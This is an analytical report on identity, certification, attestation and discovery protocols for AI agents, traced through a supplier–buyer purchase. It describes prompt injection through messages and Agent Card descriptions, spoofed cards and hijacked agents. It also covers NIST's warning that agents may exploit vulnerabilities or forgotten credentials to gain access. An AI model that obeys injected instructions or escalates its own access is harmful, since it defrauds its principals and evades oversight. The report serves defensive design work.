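SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, identifies running software. A server checks properties of the requesting process before issuing it a short-lived certificate. The supplier's other systems can then distinguish its real sales agent from an unknown program on the same network. Among the standards it assessed, *AI Identity* rated only the group containing SPIFFE ready for production. But SPIFFE doesn't establish what a process may do or will do next. The furniture maker would also need a reason to trust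 the supplier's certificate server, because a fraudster could run one too.

Verifiable credentials, which put issuers' signed statements into a common format, are better suited to dealings between strangers. The supplier could show the same credential from a business register to any customer. But a common format doesn't settle which issuers deserve trust. A Bulgarian buyer, for example, may not know whether a Canadian register checks its entries.

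Decentralised identifiers remove the need for a central account provider. The holder creates an identifier, and others look up the matching public key in a registry, such as a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). The supplier could then keep its identifier when it changes software vendors. But like a bare key pair, such an identifier provides accountability only when a credential links it to somebody.

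*AI Identity* concludes that no single standard covers an agent's identity from enrolment to removal. Commercial products don't fill this gap between companies, because they use incompatible credential formats, trust different issuers and define delegation differently. Two companies that know each other can agree on these in advance, but the purchasing agent has only just found the supplier, so it can't count on such an agreement.

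### NIST's concept paper and ten tenets

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards could apply to agents. It is a concept paper published in February for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds and documents working examples of security technology. The paper lists five areas of interest: identifying agents, authorising them, delegating access, logging their actions and tracking the data they use. Much of it consists of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, and how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what those will be.

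The paper limited the first phase to agents within enterprises, where operators have more control, and left out external agents from untrusted sources. This scope excludes the bracket order. NIST has since decided to include consumer agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, NIST's digital identity lead, said in the article that the centre had received about 650 responses. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them.

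NIST published ten principles based partly on these responses on 27 October 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, they amount to the following requirements:

- Each agent has an identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and others can trace it to whoever launched it.
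- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- Humans become involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do stay separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, captures its actions.

The tenets are meant to work together against threats such as the confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. A fraudster who cannot access the furniture maker's bank account might send a message that persuades the purchasing agent to pay him. A delegation makes clear whom the agent is acting for, and minimal access limits the loss. A fixed rule outside the language model then checks the account number against the approved one, and the result is the same however persuasive the message was.

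NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet every tenet, and its project is supposed to close the gap. The centre plans demonstrations with commercially available products, followed by a practice guide. FedScoop mentions one demonstration, outlined in September, on agents in software development. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The tenets are therefore a well-informed design brief, but it remains to be seen how well a system that follows them would keep out fraudsters.

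### Binding the owner and the code more tightly

Someone who steals the sales agent's private key could use it with different software and pass every check in the bracket chain. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by tying together the agent, its owner and its code.

In their system, the agent stores biometric data about its owner and checks anyone who tries to operate it against that data. The owner proves to an approved institution that they are a real person, then registers the agent on a blockchain, where others can look up the link between the two. The agent's identifier is a cryptographic fingerprint of its program. When another party wants to check the agent, special software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the agent is running the registered program without revealing anything else. A separate verifiable credential shows what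 the owner has allowed the agent to do.

The thief with the stolen key would now fail, because his program has a different fingerprint. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that a counterparty can check a proof within milliseconds, although producing the proof takes separate computation. But every software update changes the fingerprint, so the owner would have to register the agent again each time. A biometric check also suits a personal assistant better than an agent that works overnight for a whole purchasing department.

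Prompt injection is harder to stop this way. The biometric check prevents a stranger from operating the purchasing agent directly, but the agent has to read messages from strangers to do its job. An instruction hidden in one of those messages can change what the agent does without changing its program, so the proof remains valid.

*AI Identity*, which reviewed about 80 sources, names five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. Three are checking whether an action matches what the principal meant, keeping someone accountable through repeated delegation, and making sure an agent is still the one that received the credential. The other two are opaque, poorly enforced governance and the difficulty of sustaining such systems in operation. Binding Agent ID mainly helps with the integrity of the agent's identity. It doesn't solve the problem of intent, since even an unaltered language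 model can respond differently to the same input.

The survey argues that more engineering alone will not close these gaps and that identity systems for agents need a fresh design. Most of NIST's respondents disagree. The survey's case is strongest for long chains of agents that keep changing their instructions and tools. In a simple sale, the furniture maker doesn't need to know what the supplier meant if the law binds the supplier to any offer its agent signs within its delegated authority. Chan and colleagues note that identity binding could provide evidence that an agent entered a contract for a particular principal. But *AI Identity* found no jurisdiction with an established liability framework for autonomous agents, so the supplier might still dispute the offer in court.

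### What people lose without anonymity

An identity system that helps a defrauded buyer find a supplier can also help a government or an employer find a critic. Chan and colleagues warn that reducing anonymity, or even threatening to, could endanger people, hinder whistleblowing and discourage people from expressing new ideas. They conclude that identity binding may not be appropriate for every use of agents.

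Agents could make this privacy problem worse than it is on today's internet. A person might use one agent to look up symptoms, contact a lawyer and donate to a political campaign. If that agent shows the same identifier each time, the parties it deals with can combine their records into a detailed profile of its owner. Hiding the owner's name may not prevent this. In Binding Agent ID, the public record of each agent includes the address of its owner's identity contract, so anyone could group the agents that belong to one person and try to work out who that is.

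Identifiers also help criminals choose targets. If records of agents' activity leak, attackers can see which agents handle large payments and which websites they often visit, then plant prompt injections on those sites. A furniture maker that always identifies its purchasing agent may get better terms from suppliers, but fraudsters also learn where to send their messages.

One reply is identity escrow, in which a trusted intermediary checks the owner's identity and keeps it secret. The counterparty learns only that the intermediary knows who is responsible. If the brackets never arrive, the counterparty can ask the intermediary to reveal the owner's name or to use it on the counterparty's behalf. Internet providers already do something similar when they share user information in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to make such requests, and on what grounds.

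If a complaint is enough to make the intermediary reveal who is behind an agent, a company could unmask a whistleblower by accusing their agent of fraud. But if a court order is required, a buyer who has lost 50 euros will probably give up. The intermediary also holds a list of names that hackers would like to steal and governments may demand. Splitting the information between two intermediaries in different countries would help, since neither could reveal a name alone, but it would slow down legitimate claims.

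Another reply is to prove that a real person is responsible without saying who, using what Adler and colleagues (2024), cited by Chan and colleagues, call a personhood credential. An issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential from it. The holder can then give a website a zero-knowledge proof that they have one, and a pseudonym that stays the same on that website but differs on every other. The website can ban someone who misbehaves, and that person cannot simply return under a new pseudonym. Two websites that compare their records cannot tell that they are dealing with the same person.

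This would suit an agent that posts in a forum or books a restaurant table, where a ban is often punishment enough. It would not get the furniture maker its money back, because a buyer cannot sue a pseudonym. The proof also does not show how many agents one person runs unless the website sets a limit. People without the documents an issuer accepts could lose access to services that require the proof, and others could sell or lend their credentials.

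How much an agent should reveal therefore depends on what its counterparty stands to lose. A proof of personhood may be enough for a free service, while a 3,000-euro deposit justifies at least an identity held in escrow. If the payment goes through escrow, the furniture maker has less need to know who the supplier is.

### Which bad actors it deters

Identity binding works best against malicious principals who have something to lose. Suppose a fraudster would gain 3,000 euros, and there is a 30% chance that someone traces the fraud and penalizes him. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if he stands to lose more than 10,000 euros. A real company with machines and customers has that much to lose. A shell company with 100 euros in its account does not, even if the business register has verified it, so the register also needs to identify the people who control the company. Identification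 does little to deter a fraudster who is beyond the reach of the courts or uses a borrowed or fake identity.

Careless operators tend to have real names, assets and customers, so liability for damage gives them a reason to test their agents and limit what those agents can do. This works only if someone enforces the liability and the operator, unlike the entrepreneur with the Davos booking, sees the risk in time.

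Identity binding does not deter an attacker who controls a hijacked agent, and the attacker may welcome evidence that points to somebody else. Narrow delegations and separate identifiers still limit the harm. The logs can help investigators establish which agent sent the false bank details, but proving who hijacked it takes other evidence.

Linking an agent to a responsible person also does not deter an agent that pursues aims nobody gave it. The link does help counterparties avoid such an agent, provided the agent cannot obtain another identifier. NIST warns that even agents with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials to gain more access. An agent that does this can act under another identity and lead investigators to the wrong person, so operators need to remove unused credentials before an agent finds them.

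## Certifying what an agent is and how it is run

Knowing which company is responsible for the sales agent helps the furniture maker mostly after something has gone wrong. Evidence of how the sales agent works and who supervises it would also help the purchasing agent decide whether to pay.

A certificate can provide this evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that a counterparty has to verify both that the certificate's claim is true and that it applies to the agent the counterparty is dealing with. Otherwise, the supplier could have a well-behaved agent tested and then deploy a different one.

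### Which claims anyone can check

A certificate's value depends on what it covers. The claims in this table are illustrative and become harder to check towards the bottom.

| Claim about the sales agent | How someone could check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It runs version 4.2 of a published program | Secure hardware measures the program | The program may have flaws |
| It can use only the order book and email | A verifier compares its current tools with a certified list | Email is enough to send false bank details |
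| A person reviews every order above 5,000 euros | An auditor reads the logs and places test orders | The reviewer may approve without looking, or the reviews may stop after the audit |
| It deletes customers' drawings after delivery | An auditor inspects the code and the storage | Someone may have kept a copy elsewhere |
| It will never reveal one customer's data to another | Nobody can currently check this | Tests may miss the message that makes it fail |

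The last claim is about every message the agent could ever receive. Language models can respond differently to small changes in wording, and Reid and colleagues note that their unreliability is still hard to characterise scientifically. Testing can only limit how often the agent is likely to fail. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests without a failure, an assessor can therefore be 99% confident that

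p < 1 − 0.01^(1/n).

The limit on the agent's failure rate is 4.5% after 100 tests without a failure and 0.9% after 500. It would take about 460,000 tests without a failure to show that the agent fails less than once in 100,000 messages. Even then, the result holds only for messages like those in the tests, and an attacker will look for unusual ones. Chan and colleagues therefore advise certifiers to include only claims that current science can support, because stronger claims give a false sense of security.

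Sometimes a buyer can check the work instead of the agent. A company that orders software from an unknown agent can test the code before accepting it. The furniture maker can measure the brackets, but only after paying the deposit.

### An audit and what happens after it

If the supplier hires an assessor, they first have to agree on what to assess. Changing the agent's language model, tools, memory or surrounding software can change how the agent behaves, so the certificate should identify all four.

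The assessor sends the agent several hundred test orders, some with hidden instructions, and checks the company's records for signs that a manager really reviews large orders. The assessor then signs a statement of what it tested and found, which version of the agent and which public key the statement covers, and when the statement expires.

When the purchasing agent receives this certificate, it verifies the signature and the sales agent's key as it would for any credential, and decides whether it trusts the assessor. It then checks the scope, since an audit of data protection is no evidence about deliveries. Finally, it looks at the expiry date and asks the assessor whether it has revoked the certificate.

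All of these checks will still succeed if the supplier gives its agent a web browser the day after the audit. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calls this silent capability escalation. Binding Agent ID, the system that ties an agent to a fingerprint of its program, would not detect this change either, because an agent can acquire new tools while its program stays the same.

Zhou's remedy is to put a fingerprint of the agent's complete tool list in its certificate. Each time the agent requests access to something, a verifier computes the fingerprint of the current list and refuses access if it doesn't match the one in the certificate. The verifier also checks the chain of signatures, the agent's permission level and whether the certificate has been revoked. Together, the checks take about 97 microseconds. In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents, the system detected all seven attacks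 that Zhou tried, with no false alarms. But Zhou, who works for a technology company, designed both the system and the attacks, so the results are better evidence that the checks work as intended than that they would stop an inventive attacker.

The fingerprint covers the code of open-source tools but only a public description of closed ones, so a closed tool's maker can change what the tool does without changing the fingerprint. The comparison also depends on the tools being reported honestly. A supplier that controls the reporting software could report the old tools instead of the current ones.

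### Hardware that reports what it runs

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's operator cannot read or change. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program running there, using a key the operator cannot extract.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to show that an agent's messages pass through a guardrail, a filter meant to block harmful content. In the bracket purchase, their system would work like this:

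1. The supplier loads a public program that contains the guardrail into the enclave. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this program, called a measurement.
2. The supplier then loads its own sales agent, which stays secret. The public program passes every message through the guardrail.
3. When the sales agent answers an enquiry, the hardware signs a document containing the measurement and a fingerprint of the question and answer.
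4. The purchasing agent works out from the public code what the measurement should be and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature and whether the other fingerprint fits the conversation.

Jin and colleagues tested this on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times, and verification caught every change. The enclave made responses about a third slower on average. It also needed a machine that costs 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, which is about 18 times as much but still very little compared with a 3,000-euro deposit.

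They stress that this does not prove the agent is safe. One of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. A malicious developer can also study the public code to find out what gets through. The language model and some tools ran outside the enclave, as they usually do, so the buyer has to trust those services separately. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such hardware, likewise places external tools outside the protected boundary.

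A measurement is also of little use to a buyer who doesn't know the program. The supplier could prove that its secret sales software is running, but the furniture maker would not know whether that software is any good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how to combine attestation with an audit. An auditor inspects the secret code and signs a report that identifies it by its fingerprint, and the hardware later attests that code with this fingerprint is running. The buyer then knows it is dealing with the audited program, without seeing the code.

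In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) went further and ran the audit itself inside an enclave. The developer uploads an encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's material and the developer cannot train the model on the test questions. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the score in a public log, with fingerprints of the model and tests. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the hardware won't start if the fingerprint doesn't match.

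Their prototype shows that this works for a small model, but it was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 300-token reply to a bracket enquiry would take almost three minutes. Most of the slowdown came from running the model on a general-purpose processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to about a factor of five.

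Measuring the program only at the start misses any components the agent loads later. Omega, described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), also measures the model, the agent's policy and each request, and saves time by measuring only what is new. Common formats are still incomplete. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites a general architecture for attestation published in 2023 by the IETF, which sets internet standards. The IETF's format for reporting the result of a check was still a draft in May 2026.

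All of this relies on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust its maker, and they cite several published attacks on such enclaves. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) assumes that some authority has certified the machine's physical security as well as its authenticity. A buyer might reasonably trust an attestation from a guarded data centre more than one from a server in the supplier's back room.

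Most agents use models hosted by companies that offer no attestation. For these agents, Zhou suggests replay, in which a verifier runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the answers. This works only if the model gives similar answers each time. In a test of nine models, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched almost 99% of the time, character by character, but those from Kimi K2.5 matched only 17%. For prose, Zhou sets the pass mark at 10%, which is below the average match of 11.4% between models from different providers, so a substitute model could often pass on that measure alone. Zhou combines it with three other measures, but replay is still much weaker evidence than attestation for models whose answers vary widely.

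### A sound agent with a harmful task

A fraudster could rent a certified sales agent, leave it unaltered and instruct it to collect deposits for brackets that don't exist. The audit would still be accurate, every measurement would match, and the agent might have no evidence of the fraud. Certifying the agent therefore cannot replace checking the company behind it or holding the deposit in escrow.

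Checking what is running also won't reveal that an attacker has hijacked an agent through its messages, but monitoring the agent's actions might. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built AEGIS to do this for agents on supercomputers. Each agent gets a profile based on its task, which lists the files, tools and network addresses it may use and limits how much data it may send. A monitor on each machine records the agent's actions and regularly sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which can slow the agent down, suspend it or cancel its credentials.

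In the researchers' own tests, these limits alone caught 75% of attacks. Adding a list of known attack patterns raised that to 100%, with no false alarms on the legitimate tasks tested. But an attacker can avoid the known patterns, so the attacks that the limits missed still matter. A hijacked sales agent that emails false bank details would also stay within a profile that allows email, unless the profile specifies the account number. AEGIS also requires control of the machines the agent runs on, so the furniture maker can't impose it on the supplier, though an auditor could certify that the supplier uses something like it.

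### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

The furniture maker may want to know whether the supplier could refund the 3,000 euros if the order falls through. The supplier doesn't want to show its bank balance, because doing so could weaken its position when they next negotiate a price. Selective disclosure lets the supplier prove only that it could pay the refund.

Suppose the supplier's bank signs a credential that contains the supplier's name, its agent's public key, the date and the balance, which is 48,000 euros. With an ordinary signature, the supplier has to show the whole credential, because the buyer needs every field to check the signature. Zhou uses the BBS+ scheme, which lets the supplier show some fields and hide others. The supplier reveals the name, key and date, then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the bank signed these fields together with a hidden balance of at least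 3,000 euros.

One common way to prove the second part is to subtract 3,000 from 48,000 and write the result, 45,000, in binary. The supplier's software puts each binary digit in a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It then proves, without opening the envelopes, that each contains a 0 or a 1 and that together the digits represent the signed balance minus 3,000. A number built this way cannot be negative, so the buyer learns that the balance is at least 3,000 euros and nothing else about it.

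In Zhou's measurements, creating a selective disclosure proof took about 15 milliseconds and checking it took about 14. That is more than 140 times as long as checking an ordinary certificate, but someone buying brackets would not notice the delay.

The proof doesn't guarantee a refund. The supplier could have borrowed the money for a day, or could show the same 48,000 euros to fifty buyers who have each paid a deposit. A buyer that can choose the threshold can also work out the supplier's balance by asking repeatedly, first whether it is at least 500,000 euros, then, if not, whether it is at least 250,000, and so on. Twenty such questions would reveal any balance below a million to the nearest euro, so the supplier's agent should answer only one per order.

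### The privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the late 1990s, websites began displaying seals certifying that they respected their users' privacy. The best-known seals came from TRUSTe, whose co-founders included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The US government supported such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation, and companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed them.

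*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust. Edelman examined about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a competing seal.

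| Websites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. But 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site. It shrank but remained statistically significant when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

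The share of members that SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy also rose, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures cover all members, whereas the 5.4% covers only members among the popular sites. Edelman had no data on how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed they had behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

He attributes this to TRUSTe granting the seal too easily and revoking it too rarely. TRUSTe relied mostly on websites' assessments of themselves. Sites paid it up to $7,999 a year, and it earned nothing by turning them away. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. A spammer could get the seal about as easily as an honest shop, and probably had more to gain from looking respectable. The seal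 therefore did not meet the condition for a useful signal, which is that bad actors lose more by getting it than they gain.

Edelman suggests that members keep paying for an unreliable seal because some users are slow to learn to ignore it, or never do. The good reputation of the early members then continues to attract customers to the worse ones that join later.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its list only because of a database error. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This objection has some merit, because SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, which the seal's rules did not forbid. But Edelman thinks users saw the seal as a sign of good business practice in general.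 If so, the seal could mislead them even when it was accurate about what it covered.

In 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said these were less than 10% of its reviews over that time.

### What a certifier of agents could do differently

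Some of these problems are easier to avoid with agents. A seal on a web page stays there until someone removes it, but the purchasing agent's software can reject a certificate as soon as it expires. An assessor that skips an annual review would therefore have to sign a false statement to keep its customer certified. The software can also check whether each certificate covers what the buyer needs to know, which few online shoppers ever did.

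The certifier's incentives are harder to fix. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligence. Suppose a certifier earns $8,000 per member and must pay $100,000 if that member is a fraud. It would expect to lose money on any applicant with more than an 8% chance of being a fraud, so it would have a reason to vet applicants closely. He also suggests that regulators publish complaints about certified sites or require certifiers to do so. A marketplace for agents could go further by choosing the assessor, so that suppliers could not shop around for a lenient one.

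Stricter entry requirements might also help. BBBOnLine accepted only members of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than other sites, with only three found untrustworthy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The checks were slow, too. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants when it had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. A certifier of agents could check software versions and tool lists automatically and have its staff check claims that need human judgement, such as a claim that a manager reads the large orders.

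A marketplace could also repeat Edelman's comparison every few months, since it would know how often certified and uncertified agents end up in disputes. If the certified agents did no better, the marketplace should stop displaying the certificate.

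## How agents find and reach each other

Before the purchasing agent can check a certificate, it has to find the supplier's sales agent and open a connection to it. Two open protocols cover much of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects an agent to other agents. Both set out how the parties exchange messages but mostly leave them to decide whether to trust each other.

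The furniture maker's agent would use MCP for jobs such as reading the stock list or preparing a payment. An MCP server, a small program in front of the stock system, gives the agent a list of tools that describes each one and the inputs it needs. The agent's language model picks a tool, the software around the model sends the call, and the server returns the result. In its July release post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported almost half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public MCP tools. Stein estimated from downloads that tools that change something, for example by sending an email or editing a file, rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

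The purchasing agent uses A2A to communicate with the supplier's sales agent. The two agents exchange messages and documents without seeing each other's memory, tools or reasoning. This lets companies deal with each other without revealing how their agents make decisions, but the purchasing agent learns only what the sales agent chooses to send.

### One enquiry from start to finish

The purchasing agent starts by searching a registry for suppliers of steel brackets. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) notes that A2A has no standard registry, so each company has to find a catalogue it trusts or build one. A2A also has no standard vocabulary for what agents can do, so suppliers describe their skills in free text, tags and examples. The purchasing agent's language model has to judge whether "metal fixings for outdoor use" includes the brackets it needs.

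The registry entry leads to the supplier's Agent Card, a short file at a fixed location on the supplier's website. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the card describes the agent's identity and skills, where to send it messages, and how callers must authenticate. The supplier can also keep a longer card, perhaps with trade prices, for authenticated callers.

Attackers can misuse these cards. Ghumare describes two methods that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. A fraudster can copy a trusted company's card and change only the address, so that enquiries go to him. He can also carry out prompt injection by hiding instructions in the card's descriptions, which the purchasing agent's language model will read before the two agents exchange any messages.

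A signature on the card lets the purchasing agent detect a copied card with a changed address. Two programs may write the same card with different spacing or field order, which would make the signature check fail, so the supplier's software puts the card into a standard form before signing it. The purchasing agent's software puts its copy into the same form and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. The agent can do this even with a copy from a registry, whereas an encrypted connection only shows which website delivered the card. AG2's *Card signing*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, advises keeping the private key out of the program that serves the card, so that an intruder in that program cannot copy the key.

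But the signature can include the address of the key that verifies it, so a fraudster can sign his own card, put his own key at that address and pass the signature check. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore recommends that companies decide in advance which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do when someone revokes a key. The furniture maker could require a key that appears in a credential from a business register.

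Next, the purchasing agent opens an encrypted connection, presents the credentials the card requires and requests a quotation for 4,000 brackets. The sales agent creates a task with its own ID number. If it needs to know which finish the buyer wants, it sets the task's status to "input required" and asks. Once it has the answer, it attaches the quotation and marks the task completed.

A task can also stop because the sales agent needs a credential or a person's approval. Ghumare stresses that this paused status does not itself authorise anything. The credential should go directly to the agent that needs it, because any agent that relays it can read it.

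Making the brackets takes weeks, so the purchasing agent asks for a notification when they are ready. A2A allows the same notification to arrive twice. The furniture maker's software has to recognise the duplicate, or a second copy of "goods ready, balance due" could trigger a second payment. The payment goes through a separate protocol.

Both companies log the exchange under the task's ID number. But the purchasing agent contacted the supplier through A2A and prepared the payment through MCP, and each system keeps its own records. Unless the furniture maker writes the same ID number in both sets of records, an investigator may struggle to connect the 3,000-euro payment to the message that requested it.

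### What the specifications require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 version, makes authorisation optional, so an MCP server can accept calls from anyone. A server that does use the scheme must follow strict rules, such as rejecting any token issued for a different server. This rule stops a malicious tool from taking the purchasing agent's token and using it to enter the accounting system.

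A2A is stricter about connections. Production systems must use encryption and authenticate every request as the agent's card requires, according to rules quoted on AI Era's reference site, *A2A Protocol*. A supplier that wants enquiries from new customers could presumably declare very light requirements.

| Protocol | Security feature | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Controlling who may call a server | Optional |
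| MCP | Rejecting tokens meant for another server | Required if the server uses the authorisation scheme |
| MCP | Proving that a tool does what its description claims | Not provided |
| A2A | Encrypting connections in production | Required |
| A2A | Rejecting missing or invalid credentials | Required |
| A2A | Hiding tasks that a caller has no right to see | Required |
| A2A | Signing an Agent Card | Optional |
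| A2A | Checking the signature on a card | Recommended |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has almost no binding security requirements for servers that don't use authorisation. A security draft submitted to the IETF claims that it has none at all, which is too strong for servers that do use authorisation. An older version of the MCP specification tells developers to get the user's consent before an agent uses any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this.

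Since July, every MCP request has carried the name of the program that sent it, but the program supplies that name itself, so the name does not prove who sent the request. A sales agent run by a fraudster could follow every rule in the table. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that party validly granted the authority. They are promoting their own legal registry to fill this gap, but the two specifications support their claim.

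### Directories for strangers

The internet's Domain Name System turns a website's name into a network address. The Agent Name Service, a proposed directory, would do something similar for agents. An agent's name would include its provider, capability, version and protocol. The directory would return the agent's address and a certificate, so the purchasing agent could check that the answer was genuine.

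NANDA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab, would split the directory in two. A small central index would hold only a short signed record for each agent, which would point to a longer signed document stored elsewhere. That document would give the agent's current address, capabilities and any certificates. The supplier could then move its sales agent to a new server without anyone changing the index. NANDA's designers want a revocation to take effect in less than a second. A buyer could also get the document from an independent host, so the supplier would not learn who was looking.

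Either design could help the purchasing agent confirm that it has reached the agent it looked up, but it must still judge whether to trust that agent with a deposit. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) treats registering agents and vetting resources as separate parts of a safe system. A directory that accepts every applicant provides registration but no vetting, although some designs, such as ERC-8004, also record customer feedback.

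Whoever runs a popular directory can also refuse an honest supplier or favour one that pays. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose doing without a central directory. The purchasing agent would send out a short summary of its request, which other agents would pass on. Agents that found the request relevant would reply, and both sides would check each other's identity and past conduct before negotiating.

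Nobody could remove a supplier from the list in such a network, which would protect honest suppliers but also fraudsters. Any fraudster listening to the broadcast would also learn that a furniture maker needs 4,000 brackets. Zhang and colleagues have simulated parts of the design and built a prototype of the identity checks, but they have not tested a complete network.

### How a website can recognise an agent

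Many suppliers have only an ordinary website, which the purchasing agent would have to use much as a person does. The supplier may want to know whose agent is visiting. Visiting programs usually state their name, but any program can copy another's. The supplier can also check the visitor's network address against a list of known ones. An address is harder to fake than a name, but addresses change, and several customers of one cloud company may share them.

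Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a signature:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a fixed location on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and the request says where to find the key.
3. The visited site fetches the key, checks the signature and decides whether to admit the agent.

A malicious site cannot reuse the signature elsewhere, because the signature covers the name of the site it was made for. Someone who copies the request could still resend it to the same site before it expires, unless that site rejects repeats.

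The underlying format, HTTP Message Signatures, has been an IETF proposed standard since 2024. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group to standardise how bots and agents use it, and some large companies adopted early versions of that standard.

The signature identifies the operator, which may run agents for a million customers. If one customer misuses an agent, the supplier can complain to the operator or block all of the operator's customers, but it cannot identify the one responsible from the signature alone. A fraudster can also register a new web domain and publish a key there. Signed requests therefore help a site recognise operators it already knows, but give it little basis for judging new ones. If sites respond by admitting only a few well-known operators, small honest ones will lose access along with the fraudsters.

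### A separate entrance for agents

Agent channels, one of the mechanisms that Chan and colleagues list, separate agent traffic from other traffic. The bracket supplier could give agents their own address and keep its web shop for people. If a faulty update made thousands of purchasing agents send the same enquiry every minute, the supplier could slow down or close the agents' address, and human customers could still place orders. It could also log everything that arrives at that address without recording what people do in the shop.

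The July version of MCP makes this kind of control easier inside a company. Each request sent over the web must now name the tool in its header, which network equipment can read without opening the message. A gateway between the agents and their tools can therefore block every call to the payment tool while still letting agents read the stock list. Because the header could name a different tool from the one the message calls, something still has to check that the two match.

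The main weakness of a separate entrance for agents is that they can still use the one meant for people. Stein found a shift towards general-purpose tools, including ones that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Such an agent may look like a person to the supplier's web shop. Honest operators will probably choose the agents' entrance if it offers faster service and more complete data, but a fraudster will use whichever entrance has weaker checks. Agent channels are therefore more useful for containing accidents and hijacked agents than for stopping malicious principals.

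### Pushing the other side to a weaker format

Two programs that support several versions of a protocol have to agree on one, and an attacker can interfere with the choice. In 2014, researchers at Google described POODLE, an attack on web browsers. The attacker repeatedly broke the connection until the browser tried again with an encryption format from 1996, which let the attacker decrypt part of the traffic. The browser and the website both supported better formats, but they still accepted the old one so that they could work with outdated systems.

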